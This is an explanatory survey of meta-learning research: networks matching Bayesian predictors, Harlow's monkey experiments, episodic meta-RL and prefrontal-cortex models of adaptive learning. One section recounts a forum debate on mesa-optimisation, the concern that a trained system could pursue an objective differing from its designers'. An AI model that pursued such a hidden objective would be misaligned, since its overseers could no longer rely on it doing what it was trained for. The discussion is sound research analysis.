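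Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested whether real networks learn these differences. They trained one small transformer on coins with a θ of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with θ drawn uniformly, then ran both on the same sequences from coins with a θ of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. Exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors differed by 2.290 bits, so the two results agree to well within the statistical error of 0.015 bits.

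A Bayesian learner's extra loss from not being told which coin it has is also limited. The probability it gives to a whole sequence is an average over coins, weighted by the prior, so it is at least p(θ*) times the probability under the true coin θ*. Taking logarithms shows that the total extra loss is at most log(1/p(θ*)). With two equally likely kinds of coin, this limit is one bit, however long the sequence. For a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million, it is about 20 bits. Fast learning in this setting means starting with a high prior probability on the true coin.

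### What the memory has to hold

Ten flips can produce 1,024 different sequences, but a Bayesian predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails, which have 11 possible combinations. These counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that preserves everything relevant to future predictions.

Ortega and colleagues drew the resulting predictor as a lattice of states, one for each pair of heads and tails counts. Each flip moves the predictor to a new state, and heads then tails leads to the same state as tails then heads. They then trained an LSTM network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten flips. When they plotted the network's memory states along the two main directions in which they varied, the states formed nearly the same lattice. The network's weights determine the lattice, and its current activations determine its position on it.

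This arrangement lets the network do inference with little computation. Exact Bayesian calculation is easy for coins, but the number of hypotheses can grow very quickly in other tasks. In another of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, each symbol stands for a pair of hidden values, and every sequence uses a new random code to match the 16 possible pairs to 16 symbols. An exact Bayesian predictor has to average over all of the roughly 21 trillion possible codes, whereas a trained network does a fixed amount of computation for each new symbol. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because a large amount of computation done once, in training, is spread over every later use.

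### From predicting to acting

An agent that acts also affects what it observes. The argument extends to this case if we treat the unknown facts of a task as a hidden part of the world's state. A bandit player knows the rules but cannot see the arms' reward probabilities, so the task is only partly observed. The best policy therefore depends on the history of actions and outcomes, not just the current observation.

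It doesn't have to depend on every detail of that history. A belief state b is the set of probabilities that the agent assigns to the hidden facts, given everything it has observed. If the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new belief in each possible state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

T is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′, and O is the probability of the observation in the new state. The ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to one. In an ordinary bandit the hidden facts never change, so the sum drops out and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. The best action is the same for any two histories that lead to the same belief state.

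Kuo and colleagues used a standard example called the Tiger task. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the treasure's door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also give up one point to listen, which gives an unreliable hint. Suppose the hint is right 85% of the time. After one hint that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door yields 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so the agent shouldn't open it. A second hint of "left" raises the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.85 to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door now yields 6.7 points on average. If the hints are left, right and left, the belief is back at 0.85, the same as after a single "left", so the agent only needs to remember its current belief, which is one number.

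A bandit player's beliefs depend on the family of bandits in the same way. Suppose the left arm's reward probability is uniform between 0 and 1, and the player's first pull is of that arm and gives a reward. The player's belief about the left arm changes from Beta(1,1) to Beta(2,1), which has a mean of 2/3. If the arms are independent, this reward tells the player nothing about the right arm, and its mean stays at 1/2. If the two probabilities sum to one, the right arm's mean falls to 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

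To choose well, the player also has to consider what each pull might reveal. The value of action a in belief state b is

Q(b, a) = Σ_r P(r | b, a) [r + γ max_{a′} Q(b′, a′)],

where b′ is the belief after seeing reward r, and the value after the last pull is zero. The second term includes the benefit of choosing later actions with better information. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q is Bayes-optimal: no other policy collects more reward on average over the family of tasks. Training a network with memory to maximise average reward over that family therefore pushes it towards this policy, just as training on log loss pushes a predictor towards the posterior predictive. Exploration needs no special bonus, because the value of information is already part of the expected reward.

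Ortega and colleagues point out that a different training signal produces a different kind of agent. Suppose that during training an expert who knows the true reward probabilities always names the better arm, and the network learns by log loss to predict the expert's choice. By the same derivation as for coins, it learns to choose each arm with the probability that it is the better one, which is Thompson sampling. If the arms are independent and the first pull, on the left, is rewarded, the left arm is better with probability 2/3. This network therefore still pulls the right arm a third of the time, while the Bayes-optimal policy pulls the left arm again.

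### Comparing networks with exact Bayesian agents

The derivation describes a perfect minimiser, which real training may not find. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether it does on 14 families of tasks for which they could compute the exact solution. Ten families involved predicting coin flips, rolls of three-sided dice or continuous quantities, and four were two-armed bandits. They trained ten LSTM networks on each family, with episodes of 20 steps.

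The trained networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones, and their rewards on the bandits were essentially the same as the optimal agent's. The match persisted when the researchers extended the episodes to 30 steps. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training and then converged on the Bayesian solution.

Similar behaviour can come from different internal workings, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memories. They borrowed a test from computer science for whether one machine simulates another. They fed both agents the same history and trained a small network to translate each memory state of the first agent into a state of the second. The second agent then produced its output from the translated state. If both the states and the outputs match, the second agent simulates the first.

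The Bayesian agent simulated the trained networks very well, but the reverse was less reliable. When the researchers translated Bayesian states into network states, the outputs were sometimes clearly off. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks store more information than they need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the Bayesian agent in the same state but may put a network in two different states, and a translation can map the Bayesian state to only one of them. Training doesn't penalise the extra detail. Kuo and colleagues later applied the test to a wider set of tasks, including the Tiger task, and found that networks could reach optimal policies without such compact belief states. Training part of the network to predict what comes next brought its states closer to the Bayesian ones.

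Part of the internal evidence is weaker than it looks, because networks with random, untrained weights often matched the Bayesian states about as well as trained ones. A large recurrent network tends to reach a different state after each history of flips, so an outside observer can recover the counts of heads and tails from that state even if the network doesn't use them. Two to four directions captured 88–97% of the variation in the networks' memories after training, but also 93–98% before it. The trained networks' outputs also matched those of the Bayesian learner, and this is the convincing evidence.

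### When the match fails

Mikulik and colleagues say their result requires a network that can implement the Bayes-optimal policy and training that finds it. When they replaced the LSTM with networks whose input was a short window of recent steps, performance fell sharply. Widening the window to the whole episode almost restored performance on some tasks, but on others the improvement levelled off.

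Feder and Urbanke's task with the secret code gives a clearer measure of capacity. After 1,024 symbols, an exact Bayesian predictor was losing 0.038 bits per symbol compared with a predictor that knew the code and all the probabilities. One that ignored the paired structure was losing 0.124. Two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 in two runs, so they had apparently found little or none of the hidden structure, even though their training data contained the code and learning it would have improved their predictions. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost only 0.040.

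The derivation shows where the minimum is, but not whether gradual weight changes will reach it. Even a capable network may get stuck during training, as RL² did with 50 arms and 500 pulls. The errors may also be uneven across a sequence. According to *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025), trained predictors should do worst at the beginning, when many hypotheses are still possible.

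The guarantee also covers only tasks from the training family, in the same proportions. A learner trained only on coins with a θ of 0.9 or 0.1 predicts a fair coin badly, and more data doesn't help, as with the odd-or-even boxes. Whenever one side is ahead by two or more, the learner predicts that side with a probability of about 0.9, but it comes up only half the time. The learner then loses about 1.7 bits per flip, while predicting 0.5 would lose one bit.

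A learner in this position can still be following Bayes' rule with the wrong prior. Feder and Urbanke used this to predict a transformer's failure. They trained it on sequences in which each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of independently changing values, always under the same code, and then tested it on sequences with scrambled symbols. From the training family alone, they calculated that a Bayesian learner would go on losing about 2.24 bits per symbol indefinitely. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer was losing 2.31 bits per symbol and an exact Bayesian predictor 2.30. The transformer was far from optimal on these sequences but very close to Bayesian. This is encouraging for the account, though it covers only one kind of mismatch. The derivation does not constrain what a network does after a history that never occurs in training.

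The result also depends on the training objective. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), agents trained to maximize average reward are neutral about risk and ambiguity. Such an agent values a sure point as much as an even chance of two points or none. It also values that gamble the same whether the odds are known to be even or are unknown and even is only its best estimate. People are usually sensitive to both risk and ambiguity, and the researchers produced agents that were too by changing the training procedure.

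### Did a learning algorithm emerge?

In 2020 these findings led to an argument on an online AI safety forum, after Adam Scholl summarised the 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex and an interview with Botvinick. According to Scholl, the main result was that a second learning algorithm emerges spontaneously whenever a system has memory, learns from reward and is given a series of similar tasks. Scholl took this as tentative evidence that mesa-optimisation is likely. A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that itself searches for options that score well on some objective, and safety researchers worry that this objective could differ from the one its designers trained it on.

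The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the result was basic reinforcement learning theory. The best policy for a bandit has to depend on past rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so nobody should be surprised when a trained network uses those rewards. Scholl asked why experienced researchers had found it surprising. Shah had no good explanation and accepted this as evidence that the point was less obvious to specialists than Shah had claimed. Shah also agreed that it is reasonable to say the network learned a learning algorithm that works through its activations. By then the two disagreed mainly about how much the result should change anyone's mind.

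Shah was right that the behaviour follows from the task, as the belief-state argument above shows. But that argument only describes the best policy. Experiments were needed to test whether ordinary training finds it, and it did for small bandits but not quite for the largest ones. The experiments were therefore informative about training, even if they revealed nothing new about optimal behaviour.

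Ortega and colleagues use "spontaneous" for meta-learning that nobody planned. The word fits poorly for experiments in which researchers deliberately assembled a family of tasks and gave the network its own rewards as input. Ortega and colleagues instead consider an agent with limited memory that learns from one endless stream of data. The agent must eventually return to a memory state it has been in before, and some state will recur indefinitely. Each return works like the start of a new task, because the agent's memory is the same but the source of the data may be in a different condition. Training on a long enough stretch could therefore produce this kind of meta-learning, and the designers could not easily control what the agent learned. This argument is theoretical, and the report includes no test of it.

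The results give much less evidence about internal search. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the 2019 paper that introduced the term mesa-optimisation, agreed with Shah that the results were not new evidence for mesa-optimisation, because they concerned behaviour and not internal structure. The 2019 paper had nevertheless listed RL² among the existing systems closest to mesa-optimisation. Another participant suggested that a crude rule might be enough to explain the performance, such as usually picking whichever image had given the best rewards over the last ten steps.

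The writer Gwern Branwen answered that the case also rests on what happens inside the networks. Their units seem to track the task's sufficient statistics, which points to amortised Bayesian inference rather than a crude rule. Branwen cited the coin-flip lattice as an example. The paper by Mikulik and colleagues, published a few months later, largely supports this reply, because a crude rule would not have matched the Bayesian agent's outputs so closely across 14 families of tasks. Tracking alone would have been weak evidence, since untrained networks pass that part of the test too.

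But Bayesian inference doesn't require search. The coin task can be solved exactly by keeping two counts and doing one division. Even the Bayes-optimal bandit player that Mikulik and colleagues used for comparison doesn't look ahead while playing, because they calculated its Gittins indices beforehand. A network could match that player perfectly by keeping counts and applying a fixed function to them. Close agreement with a Bayesian agent therefore doesn't show whether a network is searching.

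A participant writing as Vaniver distinguished working out which familiar task one is facing from acquiring a new ability, and put bandits in the first group. This fits the mathematics well, since a Bayesian learner only shifts probability among hypotheses already in its prior. How limiting this is depends on the prior. Ortega and colleagues describe a family in which a random computer program generates each sequence, with shorter programs more likely. For a learner with a prior that broad, identifying the task could mean finding a rule it had never been shown. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) discusses networks trained on data from programs of limited length and running time, and warns that limited capacity and imperfect training generally leave these networks only approximately Bayesian.

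## Harlow's monkeys and tasks that return: one-trial learning and recall

The bandit and coin experiments compared networks with mathematical ideals. An experiment published by the psychologist Harry Harlow in 1949 allows a comparison with animals that learned to learn.

### From gradual learning to one trial

Harlow placed two unfamiliar objects in front of a rhesus monkey, each covering a small well, and put food in one of the wells. The monkey moved one object aside and took the food if it was there. The same two objects then returned in random left-right positions, with the food always under the same object. After a fixed number of trials, usually six, Harlow switched to two new objects, so the monkey's first choice with each pair had to be a guess.

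*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, a review by Medin (1972), includes results from eight monkeys that each worked through 344 pairs of objects. On the first eight pairs, the monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials, barely better than guessing, then improved gradually. On the last 112 pairs, they chose correctly on more than 90% of second trials, and almost all the learning took place between the first trial and the second. *Structure learning in action* reports a figure above 95% for later problems. The monkeys can't have learned a single answer that worked for every problem, because a feature that went with food in one problem might not in the next.

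Harlow called this the formation of a learning set. Botvinick and colleagues credit Harlow with the phrase "learning to learn", but Thomas (2019) reports in *Learning to learn* that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson had used it in 1942. Bateson had also drawn hypothetical graphs that closely anticipated Harlow's results.

### The same task for a network

In their 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex, Wang and Kurth-Nelson adapted the task for a recurrent network. The network received 84-by-84-pixel images of a simulated computer screen and acted by turning its view left or right. First it had to hold a small cross in the centre of its view. Two photographs then appeared, and the network chose one by turning until it was centred. The correct photograph gave a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1. The same pair appeared for six trials, with the sides chosen at random. The network was a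 larger version of the one trained on bandits, with an image-processing network feeding into it.

For the test, the researchers froze all the weights and used photographs that had never appeared in training. The successful networks guessed on the first trial and were nearly perfect from the second onward. Their curves at successive stages of training look very much like the monkeys'.

The researchers trained 50 copies of the network, which differed only in their random starting conditions, and just 14 reached maximal performance. The published curves average those 14, so the resemblance shows what this training can produce, although most copies did worse.

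The researchers also left out the early part of training, when the networks were still learning to process images, face the screen and look at the cross. For each network, they found the point where performance rose above chance and the point where it approached its ceiling, and chose six stages of training between those points. The networks' curves can therefore match the monkeys' in how performance rises within a problem without showing that networks and monkeys need similar numbers of problems.

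### A rule that is enough

The final performance requires very little memory. Harlow's student Marvin Levine described a sufficient rule, known as win-stay, lose-shift: choose the same object again if it had food under it, and otherwise switch to the other one. The rule is too simple for bandits, where one outcome is weak evidence, but in Harlow's task one outcome is conclusive. Each object starts with a probability of 1/2 of being the right one, and if the monkey finds food under object A, Bayes' rule gives

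P(A is right | food) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

A learner that follows the rule gets 5.5 out of six choices right on average, which is the best any learner can do. One-trial learning therefore shows that a learner has picked up the structure of the task, but it doesn't show whether the learner uses a full Bayesian calculation or a simple rule about the last outcome, because both produce the same curve.

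Wang and Kurth-Nelson tried to rule out simpler strategies with a variant in which the unrewarded photograph changed on every trial. A network trained on this variant did as well as the original networks. However, from the second trial on, it could succeed by choosing whichever photograph it had seen before. It was also trained separately, so its success is weak evidence about how the original networks worked.

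Psychologists had faced the same difficulty with the monkeys, because several incompatible theories fit their learning curves. Harlow thought that the correct response was available from the start and that training removed the tendencies competing with it, such as always reaching to the left. In Levine's theory, reward strengthens whole hypotheses. Following the right one is rewarded every time and following a wrong one only half the time, so the right one becomes the strongest.

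Medin proposed that monkeys come to expect food from objects in general, without learning anything abstract. This expectation draws their attention away from irrelevant cues such as position. Once they attend to the two objects, a small difference in expected reward is enough to decide their choice. A computer simulation of this theory reproduced the monkeys' learning curves and much of their pattern of errors. Medin's theory is one of several explanations of these curves that predate meta-RL.

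More detailed experiments separate the theories better, and they suggest that monkeys don't simply follow win-stay, lose-shift. Early in training, monkeys do better after a correct first choice than after a wrong one, but later the reverse is usually true. In two-trial problems designed to teach a single rule, monkeys found win-stay harder to learn than win-shift, lose-stay or lose-shift, and in a few experiments they never learned it.

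In an experiment by Lockhart, Parks and Davenport, experienced monkeys chose between two objects, and the researchers then replaced one of them. The monkeys were right on 85% of second trials when the researchers replaced the object they had not chosen, but performed at chance when the researchers replaced the chosen one. They had apparently learned only about the object they chose.

The network trained on changing photographs regularly faced the harder of these two situations. When its first choice was wrong, the photograph it had chosen disappeared and the rewarded one remained, yet the network performed almost perfectly. This may be a real difference from monkeys, but the network had practiced that variant at length, and monkeys in another experiment slowly learned to pick the object they had passed over. A fairer test would run the original networks, with their weights frozen, through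 Lockhart and colleagues' procedure.

### Counting the earlier training

The objection that meta-RL only moves the practice to an earlier stage is especially strong here. Training ran for about 100,000 episodes on each of 32 parallel copies of the task, for a total of about 3.2 million problems, over 9,000 times as many as each monkey had.

Leaving out the time the networks spent learning to see and steer reduces the difference, but they still needed more training than the monkeys. The successful networks took a median of 4,875 episodes (range 1,500 to 82,760) to go from above-chance to maximal performance, about 14 times the monkeys' 344 problems. If the median counts episodes per copy of the task, as the 100,000 figure does, the total is about 156,000.

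Botvinick and colleagues describe a cascade of learning processes, which suggests a reply. The network starts with random weights, so its training has to provide what a monkey gets from evolution, development and the laboratory problems combined.

Researchers can study development, though they can't count the problems that evolution "trained" on. In *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response*, Harlow, Harlow and colleagues (1960) compared groups of infants aged 60 to 360 days. The ability to learn a first pair of objects levelled off at about 150 days, but the youngest groups hardly formed learning sets, and even the oldest did so less well than adults. The adults' advantage could come from experience or a more mature brain, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

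Comparisons between species, which once seemed to show what evolution contributes, may be misleading. Thomas describes results from 1965 in which a rhesus monkey was right on 85% of second trials after 400 problems, while a rat and a squirrel reached only 60% after 1,800. Warren, the psychologist who published the results, later rejected this kind of comparison. The problems were visual, and primates have exceptionally good eyesight, so the rat and the squirrel may have had trouble seeing the objects.

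A later study by Bailey and Thomas supports this explanation. In each problem, they gave rats three scented ping-pong balls, with the accessible food under the one that smelled different from the other two. Three rats averaged 87% correct on the second trials of problems 16 to 30, although they never learned the general rule of choosing the odd scent. An animal may thus need few problems when they suit its senses. Good perception may be part of what evolution gives a monkey, whereas the network had to learn it from scratch.

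The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the simulation as a model of Harlow's experiment. If most of the monkeys' training came from evolution and early life, the network's gradual improvement doesn't correspond to their improvement over 344 problems. The resemblance between the intermediate curves then matters less than the fact that the network and the monkeys both ended up learning in one trial.

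### When an old pair comes back

Harlow wrote that after hundreds of problems the monkeys had a general ability to learn new ones, but would probably do little better than chance on the first trial with an old pair. This is also true of the network. The researchers reset its hidden state after every problem, so a pair it had already solved in the test was as new to it as any other.

The monkeys, however, did remember earlier problems. Medin's review cites experiments in which they retained pairs almost perfectly for at least a day after only six trials on each. In a study that Harlow coauthored, the researchers accidentally repeated 90 problems after a month, and young monkeys scored above chance on the first trials. In another study, four monkeys trained extensively on 72 pairs were about 90% correct after intervals of 30 to 210 days.

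Some of this apparent memory may be preference. A monkey that likes one object will choose it both times, and if that object is the rewarded one, the monkey will seem to remember the answer. In one series of experiments, monkeys forgot only the problems in which their first choice had been wrong. But if the researchers assign food without regard to the monkeys' preferences, preference alone gives a score of 50% over many pairs, so it can't explain a score of 90%.

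Tasks often recur outside the laboratory, and an agent that must solve each one again wastes effort. Episodic memory, the 2019 review's other remedy for slow learning, can help.

### Learning from stored events

The simplest form is episodic reinforcement learning. The agent stores each state sᵢ that it encounters, along with its return Rᵢ, the discounted reward it collected over the next several steps. It then estimates the value of a new state s from the stored returns, giving more weight to those from similar states:

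V(s) = Σᵢ k(s, sᵢ) Rᵢ / Σᵢ k(s, sᵢ).

Here k(s, sᵢ) measures the similarity between states s and sᵢ, and dividing by the total similarity makes the result a weighted average. To compare actions, the agent does the calculation for each action separately, using only the memories in which it took that action.

Suppose an agent has three memories:

| Memory | Return | Similarity to the new state | Similarity × return |
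|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The similarities add up to 1.6 and the last column to 10.4, so the estimated value is 10.4/1.6 = 6.5. If the agent now gets a return of 0 from this state, it stores a fourth memory. The next time it reaches the same state, that memory has a similarity of 1, and the estimate falls to 10.4/2.6 = 4.0. An agent that moved its old estimate a tenth of the way toward the new return would lower it only to 5.85.

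The accuracy of the estimate depends on the similarity measure. Swapping the similarities of the first and third memories would change the estimate from 6.5 to 2.75. In the deep version of the method, a neural network turns each state into a list of numbers, and states with similar lists count as similar.

One event isn't enough for the network to learn which differences between states matter, because a death in Frostbite, for example, could have several causes. A large weight change would also alter the lists the network computes for every state, so new lists would not be comparable with those already in memory, which it computed with its old weights. The similarity measure therefore has to change slowly, even though the agent stores and uses each event immediately.

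Botvinick and colleagues cite two programs that played Atari games this way. The first did well, and a follow-up learned faster by gradually adjusting how it represented the screen. Since the first did well without this adjustment, slow learning of similarity seems very helpful but not always necessary.

### Restoring earlier activity

Episodic reinforcement learning stores how well past actions turned out. A meta-RL network could store something more useful: its activations at the end of a task, which summarise what it has learned about that task. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, added a memory that saves these activations and restores them when the task returns. Botvinick was a coauthor, and the 2019 review calls the method episodic meta-RL.

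Each task comes with a cue, such as a ten-digit binary "barcode". At the end of the task, the system stores the cue together with the contents of the network's LSTM memory cells. At every step of a later task, it finds the stored cue most similar to the current one and retrieves the cell contents saved with it. The new contents of the cells are

cₜ = iₜ ∘ c_in + fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + rₜ ∘ c_ep,

where c_in is new information from the input, cₜ₋₁ is the previous contents and c_ep is the retrieved memory. The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The gates iₜ, fₜ and rₜ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each source enters. An ordinary LSTM has the first two terms, and Ritter and colleagues added the third. The outer loop trains the weights that set all three gates.

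Retrieved contents can go straight into the cells because they came from there. If a pattern meant "arm 7 gives rewards" when the system saved it, it will have the same effect on the rest of the network now. When the researchers instead supplied the retrieved pattern as an extra input, performance fell to chance. They think so many noisy inputs made it hard for the network to learn to use its last action and reward.

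In the first experiment, each bandit had ten arms, one of which gave a reward 90% of the time while the rest did so 10% of the time. The agent had only ten pulls per visit. Choosing at random yields 1.8 rewards per visit on average, and knowing the good arm from the start yields 9, so remembering the good arm from an earlier visit helps a lot. Ten barcodes, each matched to a good arm, appeared ten times each in random order. The researchers then cleared the memory and matched the barcodes to arms again, so that the weights couldn't store the answers. The agent with episodic memory got far more rewards than one without it. It also beat an agent that received the barcode as an ordinary input.

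The second experiment replaced the barcodes with handwritten characters, and each visit to a task showed a different drawing of that task's character. With frozen weights, the agent's regret on a first visit was similar to that of UCB, Thompson sampling and the Gittins index. After a few visits its regret was lower than theirs, and it kept falling with more visits. The network without episodic memory did no better on later visits than on the first. The standard methods had no memory of earlier visits either, so the comparison with them mainly shows how much remembering those visits helps.

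A third experiment closely resembles Harlow's task, but with unreliable rewards. The agent chose between two images that swapped sides at random. One image gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Images returned in new pairings, so a retrieved memory also contained information about an image that was no longer there. The agent still did better each time an image came back, which means it could use the relevant part of a memory without being badly misled by the rest.

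The researchers also tested navigation, again with frozen weights, on a grid of 16 squares with a hidden goal. The agent had 20 steps to find the goal and return to it as often as possible, starting from a random square each time. On a first visit, it searched the grid systematically. From the second visit on, it reached the goal in close to the fewest possible steps, and in the examples the researchers plotted it always took a shortest path. It earned more reward on average than any agent without memory of earlier visits could.

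It is less clear what determines when the network uses a memory. In a further experiment, on a planning task, the new gate opened more when stored memories became useful. But its average value was only slightly higher when the agent chose correctly (0.365) than when it chose wrongly (0.358). Ritter and colleagues acknowledge that, with such a small difference, other processes may also be involved.

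The experiments also made recognition easy. The barcodes were exact labels, and the system that judged whether two drawings showed the same character had been trained separately beforehand. The agent therefore never had to learn which tasks were alike, the part of episodic learning that should take slow training. It also didn't have to decide when to store a memory, because the researchers marked where each task ended. Harlow's monkeys had no such labels and had to recognise each problem from its objects.

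## Changing reward rates: the prefrontal cortex proposal and adaptive learning rates

The networks described so far kept learning after their weights stopped changing. In their 2018 paper, Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed that the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that contributes to planning and decisions, works the same way. In their theory, dopamine slowly trains this region, which then learns quickly through its own activity.

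### Two learning systems in one brain

In the standard theory of dopamine, brief changes in dopamine release signal the reward prediction error. This signal changes the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, mainly in a deep brain structure called the striatum. As a result, actions that turn out better than expected become more likely. This is model-free learning, and its results are stored in synapses.

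Evidence for this theory built up over two decades, but so did findings from the prefrontal cortex that it didn't explain. Neurons there track the animal's recent actions and rewards, the current value of its options and its next choice. These signals change from trial to trial and are the components of a complete reinforcement learning procedure, so the brain seemed to have two systems for reinforcement learning. Some researchers suggested that dopamine handles model-free learning and the prefrontal cortex handles model-based learning. But dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of a task's structure, which a purely model-free system should lack.

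### The three premises

Wang and Kurth-Nelson start from three assumptions that other researchers had already made separately:

- The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the parts of the striatum, its neighbouring structures and the thalamus that it connects to. This network receives perceptions and information about recent actions and rewards, and it produces actions and estimates of value.
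- Dopamine carries a reward prediction error that adjusts the network's synapses by model-free reinforcement learning.
- The animal faces a series of related tasks.

The bandit networks learned to learn under essentially these three conditions. According to Wang and Kurth-Nelson, whenever all three hold, a second learning algorithm arises in prefrontal activity. On this view, the brain has two reinforcement learning systems because the outer loop, driven by dopamine, trains the inner loop, which is prefrontal activity. The proposal keeps the standard account of what dopamine signals.

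The simulations greatly simplify the first premise. Except in the Harlow task and one experiment on dopamine, a single network of 48 LSTM units represents the whole prefrontal system, with no separate regions. The gates of an LSTM resemble the way the striatum is thought to control what enters prefrontal memory, but LSTM networks inspired that theory of the striatum, so the resemblance is not independent evidence. Wang and Kurth-Nelson aimed to reproduce the general pattern of each finding and did not tune the network to match the data closely.

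### Targets that become more rewarding when ignored

The first data set comes from monkeys that chose between two targets by looking at one of them. Each target had a base probability p₀ of receiving a reward on every trial, and a reward stayed there until the monkey collected it. If the monkey has passed over a target n times in a row, the probability of finding a reward there is

p = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹.

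Suppose the base probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. After the monkey has ignored the poorer target four times, that target's probability of reward is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, slightly higher than the richer target's 0.40. A monkey that always chose the richer target would get 0.40 rewards per trial, while one that tried the poorer target on every fifth trial would get 0.45. The second monkey would make four-fifths of its choices at the richer target and collect about four-fifths of its rewards there. Psychologists call this matching, and monkeys do it in tasks of this kind.

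Tsutsui, Grabenhorst and colleagues (2016), in *A dynamic code for economic object valuation in prefrontal cortex neurons*, recorded 205 neurons in two monkeys doing such a task. The base probabilities changed without warning, typically after 50 to 150 trials. The activity of 58% of the neurons was related to the value of a target. In 23%, activity reflected the previous choice or reward early in a trial and current value later in the same trial. The neurons appeared to turn recent experience into an updated value, although recordings alone can't show whether that calculation happens in the prefrontal cortex or elsewhere.

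Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained their network on about 15,000 episodes of this task, each with different base probabilities, and then froze its weights. The network matched its choices to its rewards much as monkeys do, even for base probabilities it had not seen in training. Its units carried information about the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two and the current value.

The network's behaviour is better evidence for the theory than the activity of its units. The network receives its last action and reward as inputs and has to output an estimate of value, so we should expect its units to reflect all three. The coin experiments showed that even networks with random weights can retain a good record of past events, so a fair test would compare the trained units with untrained ones.

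The simulation also can't show whether the network represents the value of each option separately, as the monkeys' neurons mostly did. Tsutsui and colleagues found that 86% of value-related responses tracked the value of one target without tracking the other. In the simulation, the values of the two actions were almost perfect opposites (a correlation of −0.95), so a unit that tracked one would seem to track the other.

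### How quickly to change one's mind

The second data set concerns the speed of learning. When a learner only has to estimate an option's immediate reward, the update rule for values loses its term for future reward and becomes the delta rule:

V ← V + α(r − V).

Here r is the latest reward and α is the learning rate. Suppose an option has given a reward of 1 on 80% of trials, and V is 0.8. The table compares the effects of a low and a high learning rate.

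| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| V after a single failure | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Average V five trials after the true rate falls to 20% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Typical random error in V while the true rate stays at 80% | 0.09 | 0.20 |

With α = 0.4, the learner's estimate responds quickly to the fall, but it also swings widely with each run of luck when nothing has changed. With α = 0.1, the estimate is steadier but takes longer to catch up. The low rate also gives the learner a longer memory. An outcome from ten trials ago counts 35% as much as the latest one, compared with less than 1% at the high rate. A learner should therefore use a low rate in a stable world and a higher one in a volatile world, where reward rates change often.

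In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) tested whether people do this. Eighteen participants repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which was correct on each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but which colour this was switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first. Each rectangle also showed how many points it would give if correct, so people sometimes picked the less likely colour for a larger prize.

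The researchers fitted the delta rule to each person's choices and found higher learning rates in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first. In a second experiment, 18 people did a shorter version in a brain scanner. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the front of the brain, rose with estimated volatility when people saw the outcome. People with a stronger volatility signal there tended to have higher learning rates overall.

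### A learning rate that nobody programmed

Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained their network on 40,000 episodes of 200 choices each, in which stable and volatile periods alternated unpredictably. They then froze the weights and tested the network on a task modelled on the human one. The network has no explicit learning rate α, so they inferred one by fitting the delta rule to ten choices at a time. The inferred rate was higher in volatile periods, as in people. When they applied the same method to a simulated learner with a constant rate, they recovered that rate, so the method didn't cause the shift.

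On average, 37% of the network's 48 units (about 18) had activity that tracked whether the current period was volatile. Wang and Kurth-Nelson compare this with the cingulate signal. The units that tracked volatility could control the learning rate, but the correlation doesn't show that they do. One test would be to change their activity during a stable period and see whether the network starts to learn faster.

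The algorithm that trained the weights had a learning rate of 0.00005, far below the rates inferred from the network's choices. A delta rule with that learning rate would need nearly 14,000 trials to move its reward estimate halfway to a new value. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the outer one scales changes to weights and the inner one describes changes in estimated reward. Still, the inner loop differed from the outer loop that produced it, because its learning speed changed with volatility.

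Adjusting the learning rate was unusually useful in the training tasks. In volatile periods, the better option was always rewarded and the other never was, so one outcome was enough to identify the better option. The two switched every five trials on average. In stable periods, the options were rewarded 75% and 25% of the time, so a single outcome was much less informative. Wang and Kurth-Nelson linked volatility to reliability because adjusting the learning rate otherwise makes less difference to reward. They report similar results without the link but do not show them. The published result therefore shows that training can produce a flexible learning rate, but it is weaker evidence that people's everyday experience would produce one.

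### Built in or learned?

Behrens and colleagues had explained their results with a learner they designed by hand. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate the current reward probability, how often that probability changes (the volatility), and how often the volatility itself changes. A series of surprising outcomes raises the volatility estimate. The estimate of the reward probability then becomes less certain, so each new outcome changes it more, without anyone setting the learning rate directly.

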